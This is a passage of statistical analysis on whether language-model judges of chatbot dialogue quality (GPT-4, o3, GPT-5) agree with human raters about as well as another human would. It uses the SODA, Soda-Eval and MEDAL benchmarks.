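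A language model judge with a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 may still predict a panel's average rating as well as another human rater would. The published agreement figures allow a rough check of this.

In the SODA test, Mendonça and colleagues correlated each rater's overall scores with the average of all three raters and got 0.74. That average seems to include the rater's own score, which raises the correlation. Even three people rating at random would get √(1/3) = 0.58. If any two raters correlate at ρ, the expected value is √((1 + 2ρ) / 3), so 0.74 corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.33. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three raters then has a reliability of 0.59. A fourth similar rater would correlate with that average at √(0.33 × 0.59) = 0.44.

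The next table applies the same reasoning to Soda-Eval, which has five raters. For MEDAL, it uses Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality, which averages 0.38 over the four languages with two raters. The ranges for MEDAL depend on whether the judge's scores are compared with one rater's or with the average of two raters'.

| Test | Judge | Judge's correlation | One more person | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
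| SODA dialogues | GPT-4 | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.54) | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Soda-Eval responses | GPT-4 | 0.73 (0.62 to 0.81) | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| MEDAL dialogues | o3 | 0.49 (0.43 to 0.55) | 0.38 to 0.45 | 0.61 to 0.74 |

On these estimates, strong judges predict ratings of overall quality about as well as another human rater from the same pool. GPT-4's result on SODA, which Mendonça and colleagues present as a failure, is also consistent with this.

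However, these estimates are sensitive to how human agreement is measured. If the SODA average left out each rater's own score, an additional rater would reach about 0.77, far ahead of GPT-4. Unlike correlation, alpha also counts differences in raters' strictness as disagreement, so the human figures for MEDAL are probably too low.

The MEDAL raters, however, clearly beat every judge at finding specific problems. A chatbot team can therefore rely on a judge more safely for an average quality score than for identifying which conversations lacked empathy.

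Newer models may have narrowed that gap. MEDAL's newest judges, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, date from 2025. Among the OpenAI models in the benchmark, GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4.1 at predicting overall quality, but the limited reliability of the ratings and the way the dialogues were chosen may both have hidden an improvement. A current model could be tested on the same 600 dialogues without new human ratings. That test would still favour judges that detect what GPT-4.1 detects, and the dialogues would still come from small and medium-sized open chatbots. A test on the conversations of current chatbots would need new human ratings, and preferably some dialogues chosen at random.
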